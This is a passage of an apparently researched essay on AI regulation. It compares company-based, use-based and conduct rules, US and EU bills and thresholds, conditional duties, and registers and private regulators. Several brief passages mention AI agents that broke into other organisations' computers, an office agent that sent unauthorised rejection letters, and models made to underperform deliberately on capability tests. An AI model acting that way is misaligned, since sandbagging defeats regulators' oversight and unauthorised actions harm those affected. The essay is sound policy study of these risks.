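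Apollo's conversations with staff are also restricted, since it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that some can speak freely only with pre-approved employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but that it falls short of what Altman promised.

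Gyges makes a more basic objection to the comparison with banks, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order it to change its practices. One advantage of the voluntary version is that METR publishes its reports, while bank examiners' reports are generally confidential. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

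### The case for regulating use

Many people in the technology industry oppose regulating either models or their developers. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes attacking someone with a hammer, but it has no special rules for making hammers. The firm argues that rules for building models burden small developers without changing whether a fraudster is liable for fraud.

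According to AI-Radar's summary, the IEEE Spectrum article *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* argues that licences would restrict law-abiding companies and miss the rest, because anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost. It recommends that regulators instead sort deployments by risk and impose more duties on riskier ones, starting with transparency for ordinary consumer products.

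Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare AI models to cars. A small Fiat driven at 90 miles an hour by an inexperienced teenager is more dangerous than a large Ford truck driven carefully at 10, and the same speed limits apply to both. Frazier and Reddie would judge a model by whether its training data suit its intended setting. A model trained on records from North American hospitals, for instance, may perform badly in a rural African clinic. But their analogy omits the safety standards that both vehicles must meet before anyone can sell them.

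The best version of this position may be the one Ball held in May 2024. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* distinguishes rules about using a technology from rules about conduct. The EU AI Act restricts AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, although a manager may lawfully guess an employee's mood from their face. A conduct rule would treat the two alike, and would treat fraud the same way whatever tool the fraudster used. Such a rule needs no definition of AI, so a new kind of product can't make it obsolete. It also applies to a lone user with a downloaded model, whom a $1 billion trigger would never cover.

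An article in Fortune (2026) extends this approach to agents. Nobody can certify an agent in advance for every tool and setting, because some of the tools don't exist yet. The article proposes to regulate agents more like driving or medical practice, by continuously evaluating what they do in the real world. This is better than a fixed list of uses, and a reviewer following the office agent's work might have noticed when it started sending rejection letters. But an agent has nothing to lose that is comparable to a doctor's licence. A regulator would need a company to answer for the agent and supply its records, which would bring back some of the company supervision the approach is meant to avoid.

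### Four changes in the technology

*General-purpose models.* A company-based rule would have covered ChatGPT's developer without anyone deciding what ChatGPT was for, provided the developer spent enough. The EU's list of uses could not do this. Conduct rules would also have applied, but neither they nor a company-based rule would automatically give the CV company the information it needed about someone else's model. Supervising the developer also doesn't ensure that an employer ranks applicants fairly, so discrimination law would still be needed.

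*Inference scaling.* Both approaches work well here because neither counts training compute. A rule covering OpenAI as a company would have applied to o1 and to the much smaller o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. A gap remains for customers who spend heavily on running a downloaded model. They do no research and may be quite small, so only conduct rules would apply to them.

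The company-based approach is weaker for agents. It would probably cover the largest developers of personal agents, but not the software company that built the office agent or the engineering firm that gave it access to email. Much of an agent's risk comes from the decisions such firms make. Conduct rules apply to all of these firms, but some, such as the American hacking law, require an intention that nobody had. Negligence law doesn't require intention, but it usually takes effect only after the damage.

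Regulating the company has its clearest advantage when a developer uses a model only internally. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) stresses that regulating the firm can cover every model it builds, for internal or public use. The San Francisco developer would have to report on its model from January if its budget was large enough. A use-based law could in theory cover engineers who use a model to write code, but few legislators would list programming as a sensitive use, and officials cannot classify a use they don't know about.

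The two approaches therefore work better together than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly agree, since they would keep rules for models and uses but give them a smaller role.

### Objections to company-based rules

The most serious objection is that small companies and individuals can also have capable models. At the rental price used above, the compute for the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $2.3 million, less than 0.25% of the $1 billion trigger. That excludes staff and earlier experiments, but someone who downloads a finished model pays for none of this. Open models have tended to trail the leading models by months to a few years, so a danger that supervisors find at a large company may soon exist outside it.

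Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if very dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer to that problem. They doubt that restricting possession of models would work without international coordination, and worry that it would infringe on personal liberty. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Supervising the largest developers could still help by giving governments some warning, but only if governments use that time to prepare.

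A developer spending $1.8 billion a year could also try to avoid regulation by dividing the work between two subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have tests for treating connected firms as one, and they expect evasion to be obvious among so few companies. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a partnership in which one company pays for the computing, an independent laboratory does the research, and neither controls the other. Banks got around the accounting test for conduits by selling small notes to outside investors, so lawyers would probably explore such partnerships.

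A third concern is that supervision could entrench the companies already under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue the reverse, since a high spending threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance. But a company whose research budget rises from $990 million to $1.01 billion would take on every duty at once, and might prefer to sell itself to a larger rival that has a compliance department. Ball also expects the leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for the industry, which could raise costs for smaller firms that the law exempts. Increasing duties gradually with spending would reduce the sudden burden at the threshold but complicate the law.

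Whole-firm supervision also gives officials a lot of discretion. They would have to judge whether a company's security is adequate or its testing thorough, often relying on the company for expertise. In 2004, American banking agencies halved a proposed capital charge after hearing mainly that it was too high. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough to AI and proposes competing private certifiers, which the government would authorise and oversee. Developers that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition could improve the certifiers' methods, but it could also reward the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but an opt-in scheme would not bind developers that prefer to risk the lawsuits.

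### Company triggers in statutes and bills

California and New York already set thresholds for both the model and the company. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. Counting affiliates makes it harder to split a firm to avoid the rules, but revenue is a poor measure because a developer may not sell anything. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, keep all its models in-house and have no revenue. Under SB 53 it would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover such a laboratory.

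Several 2026 proposals in Congress mainly target developers. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that draft legislation circulating that month left most companies that only deploy AI outside its direct scope. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe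 models*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills as the main contenders by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A White House body called the SI Force has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

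These bills combine oversight of companies with control over models, and the balance affects what they would cover. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give officials much more power over a launch than California has, but a licence needed only for release would not by itself affect the San Francisco developer while it kept its model in-house.

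## Broad standards and rules that update, 2025 to 2026

A rule aimed at companies still needs a number or a definition, which lawmakers must choose before they vote. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending, for example, would cover a different set of companies after ten years of inflation and cheaper computing. Lawmakers can try to make a rule last by defining what it covers by function, letting an agency change the details, or writing duties that begin only when AI gains a certain ability. They can also create institutions that study the technology and revise the rules as they learn.

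### Citrus groves and crypto tokens

In the early 1940s, the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove to the public, including guests at its resort hotel. Most buyers were professionals from other states who knew nothing about growing fruit. A sister company offered to tend the trees, pool the harvest and pay each owner a share of the profits, generally under a ten-year contract that the owner could not cancel. The SEC sued because Howey had not registered the offer as a sale of securities. Two lower courts saw only an ordinary land sale with a management agreement.

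The Securities Act of 1933 lists familiar instruments such as stocks and bonds, and vaguer ones such as the "investment contract", which it does not define. The U.S. Supreme Court defined the term in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). An investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits solely from the efforts of others. The Court called this definition "a flexible rather than a static principle" and found that Howey's sales met it even though the buyers held deeds to land.

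The test has lasted because it concerns the relationship between investor and promoter, whatever the promoter is selling. In 2017 the SEC applied it to digital tokens sold by an online investment organisation called The DAO, without needing a new statute.

Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. Every buyer had inspected the land before paying, and nine of the 51 had not hired the sister company. He doubted that Congress meant to cover "every innocent transaction" merely because other sellers might use a similar arrangement to evade the law.

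### The music player outside the definition

Congress used a much narrower definition in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Digital recorders could make near-perfect copies of music, and copies of those copies. The act required makers of "digital audio recording devices" to pay royalties and include a system that checked a recording's copyright status and whether it was already a copy. A device counted only if its recording function was designed or marketed primarily for copying a "digital musical recording". That term meant a physical object, such as a compact disc, that held only sounds and material incidental to them.

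In 1998 the record industry sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. Users loaded songs onto a computer and then copied them to the Rio. The industry lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999). The Audio Home Recording Act applied to devices that copied from objects containing only sounds. The Rio copied only from hard drives, which also hold programs and databases, so the act did not cover it. The act did not cover the computer either, because copying music was not its primary purpose. Files could therefore be "laundered", in the court's word, by passing through a computer.

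The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had the same weakness. A rule that depends on a product's main purpose tends to miss general-purpose products, such as personal computers and language models. Adding a phrase about future technology may not help. An earlier draft of the 1992 act covered sounds fixed "by any method now known or later developed", but it still required an object that held only sounds.

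Congress knew that computers could copy music. Diamond produced an affidavit from someone involved in the negotiations, who said that computers were excluded as a compromise because the computer industry would otherwise have fought the bill. The court thought the act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". Legislators probably did not expect the loophole to become so important. MP3 compression made music files about twelve times smaller, and faster connections then made it practical to send them over the internet.

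### What breadth costs in certainty

The Howey test covers new products, but their sellers may not know whether they are breaking the law. From 2017 the SEC applied the test to crypto assets mostly by bringing enforcement cases, which critics called "regulation by enforcement". Regulators, courts and companies disagreed about the results, especially for tokens that investors resell to one another.

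In March 2026 the SEC (2026) published an interpretation that sorts crypto assets into five categories, after receiving more than 300 written submissions. The agency accepted that confusion about its views might have discouraged business or driven it abroad. The interpretation draws some fine distinctions. If a company gives free tokens to people who tested its software and announces the gift only after the testing period, the testers have invested nothing, so the tokens do not become part of an investment contract. The interpretation does not cover a gift announced beforehand to attract testers, so a company planning one needs legal advice.

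This is also the best available reply to the complaint about uncertainty, since an agency can publish detailed guidance and revise it while courts keep the broad test. But the SEC's guidance came almost nine years after its report on The DAO. Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies the Application of Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* lists decentralisation among the questions the guidance leaves open. Mondaq's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* reports that several SEC staff members thought Congress would have to settle the difficult questions.

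For AI, a functional definition suits duties of care and honesty better than duties that require preparation. A rule that anyone supplying software to act for a customer must take reasonable care to keep it within the customer's instructions would cover the Lisbon travel agent, the office agent and products nobody has built yet. But if developers must notify the government before a training run, they have to know in advance whether the duty applies, so it needs a precise threshold that someone has to keep updating.

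### Thresholds that officials can change

Under *Article 51*, the AI Act's rule on systemic risk, the European Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that it writes itself. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

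The Commission had kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP as of 27 July 2026, the date of that text. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made the threshold review a priority for the year but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

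Doing the work in that order is convenient but risky. A higher compute threshold would exclude models that are no longer unusual, but it still would not cover capable models trained with less compute. The Commission would need good criteria to identify those.

The wording of Article 51 also makes delay easy, because the Commission "shall" make a change when "necessary" but decides for itself when that is. American stock exchanges had a similar problem when trading halts were triggered by drops of a fixed number of points. They solved it by switching to percentages, which adjust as the market rises. A compute threshold could be set as a fraction of the largest known training run. It would then rise with the most advanced models, but an older model could fall below it and no longer be covered, even though it remained just as dangerous.

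California's SB 53 delegates less authority. The annual review of its definitions can produce only recommendations, which take effect if the legislature enacts them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well the process works.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado explains why the review matters. No model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold when the Biden administration chose it in 2023, but Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado wants Congress to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition of frontier AI based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

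Critics of delegation object that unelected officials would make choices that belong to legislators, and that companies can't plan around a number that keeps changing. Supporters usually reply that the legislature sets the purpose and limits of the power, and the agency gives notice before using it. American constitutional law similarly requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for breaking this rule since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in June 2025.

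Two other decisions matter more in practice. In 2022 the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, though Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Courts would therefore probably uphold a new law requiring an agency to keep a compute threshold in line with a stated risk, but they would probably reject an agency's attempt to license AI models under an old statute that never mentions them. These decisions make it harder for federal agencies to apply old statutes to AI, as the SEC did to crypto, so Congress would have to provide for updates when it writes the law.

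### Duties that wait for a capability

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified capability. Article 51 partly works this way, since technical evaluations can put a model in the upper tier regardless of its training compute. SB 53 leaves the conditions to the developer, which must publish the capability thresholds it uses for catastrophic risk and explain what it will do when a model crosses one.

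Leicht considered this idea in *A Moving Target*, written in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht was glad the moratorium had failed, because governments might need to act on AI at short notice, but argued that neither side had properly asked when it is too early to regulate a fast-moving technology. The essay opens with the fall of Singapore in 1942, when the Japanese army attacked from the north after the British had built heavy fortifications against an attack from the sea to the south.

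Leicht thought AI lawmakers kept making the same kind of mistake. The EU had twice aimed its AI Act at a technology that developers then moved past, and the leading models of 2025 would have been hard to classify under California's vetoed SB 1047. Leicht admitted not knowing whether an ideal law should cover models, systems or companies, or whether it should set rules in advance or impose liability afterwards.

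Leicht guessed that developers would train agents with a lot of reinforcement learning and then give them a lot of inference compute to work alone for long periods. Agents might then replace workers one sector at a time, starting with fields such as software where a computer can check the answers, so retraining programmes would have to follow the same order. But another training method could change all of these conclusions, and Leicht saw no reliable way to tell which methods would last. Chip purchases are little help because the same chips suit many methods, and outsiders sometimes learn of a research advance only when it appears in a product. Economic effects are easier to observe, but a sudden jump in ability could do harm before those effects appear in the statistics.

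Leicht then examined rules that do not depend on any particular method, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside testing. Leicht supports all of these but considers them too small for the problem, and argues that they also make poor politics, because a politician who calls AI the greatest risk in history looks odd proposing a reporting requirement. Even liability law, which seems general, works better for ordinary products than for agents whose actions are hard to attribute to anyone.

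Conditional rules look like the answer, because they can be ambitious without taking effect too early. Leicht gives two reasons why they would fail:

- *Measurement.* A vague condition, such as the judgment of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure when their duties will begin. A precise one, such as a benchmark score, invites manipulation. Developers could train a model to do well on the test or, worse, have it underperform deliberately so that the rule never applies.
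- *Political reward.* Voters give little credit for a law that does nothing for years and may never do anything. Leicht thinks such laws could still pass on obscure subjects, where legislators care mainly about results, but AI was becoming too prominent for that.

A legislature can reduce the measurement problem by changing who bears the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 under its own conditional policy. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. A law written the same way would give developers less reason to let a model underperform on a capability test, since an unconvincing result would not end their duties. Regulators would still need to check the tests, and proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability could be expensive for small companies.

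Leicht concluded that nobody knew enough in 2025 to pass comprehensive AI regulation, and that advocates should first find reliable signs that a technical approach will last, or design conditional rules that politicians want to pass. Meanwhile, governments could improve transparency, their own expertise and society's ability to withstand shocks.

### The argument for waiting, tested in 2026

A sound general argument supports Leicht's conclusion. A legislature that waits can learn from events, while one that acts early may protect outdated rules and use up political support it will need later. Waiting is worthwhile if the legislature does learn and little goes badly wrong in the meantime.

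The EU's experience with its high-risk rules supports the case for waiting. The EU passed a comprehensive law before the standards needed to apply it were ready, and in June 2026 it postponed the high-risk duties. Raposo, who considers the AI Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and writes that Brussels only gave itself more time. If that is right, the EU took on the political burden of regulating early and still has most of the difficult work to do.

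The rules for general-purpose models are better evidence for acting early. Because the EU had enacted them in 2024, the Commission had rules to enforce when agents began breaking into other organisations' computers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the powers the Commission gained in August included fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. A government that had waited for the technology to settle would have had to rely on the companies' goodwill or on older laws.

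Dario Amodei's call in September for outside evaluators, which preceded METR's work inside Anthropic, supports the same conclusion. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Europe had written much of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack because of a bargain over how much harm an incident must cause to qualify, not because lawmakers regulated the wrong thing. More time to study the technology would not necessarily have changed that bargain.

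Leicht's technical guess also turned out well. Agents trained with reinforcement learning and given long periods to work were still the main line of development in late 2026, so a law written around them in mid-2025 would not yet have been obsolete. This suggests that the argument for waiting was somewhat too pessimistic about predicting a year or two ahead, though it does not prove that legislators could safely have relied on the guess, since the essay's point was that nobody could be sure.

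The politics also changed, as Leicht had warned they might. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The main bills before Congress a month later would let the government block dangerous models. These go much further than the modest measures that Leicht thought politicians would find unattractive.

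Leicht was right about detailed rules for every use of AI, and the EU's postponement is good evidence of that. But the events of 2026 do not support waiting to give officials powers to get information, inspect models and stop dangerous activity. Leicht favoured some of these powers but underestimated how much they would matter.

### Sensors without reflexes

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) argues that no legislature can write a rule that will suit AI for decades, because AI develops new abilities that nobody can deduce from earlier systems. Schrepel would judge a law by how well it adapts, and scored eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 on fourteen criteria.

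About three-quarters of the laws require someone to collect data on their effects. Only one, the Digital Services Act, requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Two require machine-readable reports. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make a review or revision optional, and in all eight only the Commission can start a revision. The Cyber Resilience Act's first review is not due until 2030. In Schrepel's view, the laws can detect problems but cannot respond to them.

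Schrepel proposes four changes:

- Legislators would keep basic principles, such as liability and fundamental rights, in the main law and put technical thresholds in instruments that officials can change quickly.
- Regulators would receive a continuous stream of incident reports and performance data.
- National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could force a review once evidence passed a set level.
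- Regulators in different fields would share what they learn, so that changes to privacy or competition law fit the rules for AI.

Schrepel's criticism of optional reviews applies to the compute threshold, which the Commission has the power to change but has not. Some of Schrepel's other criticisms of the AI Act go too far. Schrepel writes that the Commission cannot remove uses from the Act's high-risk list, only add them, but Article 7 allows removal if a use no longer poses significant risks and overall protection does not fall. Outsiders also have slightly more influence than the study suggests, because a panel of scientists can formally alert the Commission about a particular model, although the Commission decides how to respond.

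The Howey test is a partial counterexample to the thesis because its wording has hardly changed in 80 years. But courts and the SEC have spent those years interpreting it for new products, which is a slow form of the adaptation Schrepel wants.

Letting more groups start a review also invites competing requests. France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to help their companies, and a group worried about catastrophe might demand a lower one the next month. Schrepel proposes requiring evidence above a predetermined level before a review can begin. This would stop frivolous requests, but choosing the level raises the same measurement problems as a conditional rule.

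Better information would help under any of these designs, though even a continuous stream of data is of little use if nobody can check it. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Yicai, 2026). Days before the Commission's new powers began, Stan (2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. Uuk describes an open letter, signed by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their compute and test results.

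### Registers of models and agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) wants governments to build ways to gather such information before they decide most of the rules. States already register companies, cars, doctors and pesticides, partly because officials need to be able to find what they regulate. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a similar national register for the most advanced AI models.

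A developer that wanted to deploy such a model in the country would tell the government how much compute and data it had used, how many parameters the model had, where the data came from, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The information would stay confidential, and officials would use it to learn what needed regulating. The first threshold was just above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield chose it because governments lacked knowledge of models above that size, not because models became dangerous there, and expected it to change.

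Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a worker is legally allowed to work. Their software might check every time it called the model. If one developer discovered a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend registrations, and law-abiding customers would stop using the models almost at once. Foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted those customers.

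This answers the argument for waiting, because a government with a register learns while it waits. The main gap is again that the duty begins when a developer seeks to deploy a model, so the San Francisco developer with an internal model would have nothing to register. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check the register. A criminal would not check it, so suspension can't stop misuse of a model people have already downloaded.

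Hadfield proposes a second register, for AI agents, that the courts would use. Suppose an agent running an online shop orders $20,000 of stock from a supplier and never pays. The supplier can sue only if it can find a responsible person. When a company does business in an American state, it must name someone there to receive legal papers, so nobody has to trace its shareholders. An agent's registration would similarly identify the person or business that answers for it. Trading partners would have to check the registration, and nobody who obeyed the law would do business with an agent that had lost it.

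Such a register would fill the gap Mills found in British banking, where a bank cannot readily tell a genuine agent from an impostor. It would help less with agents like those that entered Hugging Face, because those agents made no contracts and showed no credentials. Hadfield also thinks the law might one day let agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. That could leave victims with a claim against an agent that has no money, so Hadfield would require agents to hold assets or insurance.

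### Competing private regulators

Registers help officials find models and agents but do not give officials the expertise to write technical rules. To bring in that expertise, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets". The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars or a maximum level of bias in hiring software. It would license several private regulators, each of which would work out the tests and procedures needed to achieve those outcomes. Every AI company covered would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

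The idea resembles Ball's private certifiers, except that companies could not opt out. Hadfield argues that it would correct two faults in existing methods. First, governments leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to companies and industry standards bodies, although elected officials ought to make it. Second, the science of testing AI is still immature, and developing it will take more money and talent than public agencies can attract. Competing firms could raise that money from investors and would profit from inventing cheaper and better tests.

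AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, but points out that a regulator loses all its business if it loses its licence. The government can credibly threaten to revoke a licence because other licensed regulators could take over the customers, and competitors have a reason to report cheating. Hadfield claims only that private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones, which also face lobbying, small budgets and staff who later work for the industry.

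Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. The SEC had officially recognised the largest agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. The agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed, yet the SEC did not withdraw recognition from any of the three largest. Customers and other rules had come to depend on them, so the threat of withdrawal was less credible than it looked. Hadfield's design would need enough competing firms, and easy enough switching between them, to avoid the same problem.

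American law may also limit the private firms' power. Hadfield cites FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, as a familiar example, but the SEC must approve FINRA's rules. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could shut a company out of the market would probably need similar government review, which would slow it down.

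The scheme should work best where the government can count results. Officials can compare the accident rates of driverless cars every month and see which private regulator's customers do worst. They can't do this with Hadfield's example of biological weapons, where the requirement is that a model not make an attack more likely. Ten years without an attack might mean that a private regulator's tests are excellent, or that nobody tried. American bank regulators made a similar mistake in 2004 when they relied on a record of low losses to set the charge on short-term guarantees. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge the tests directly, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the private firms.
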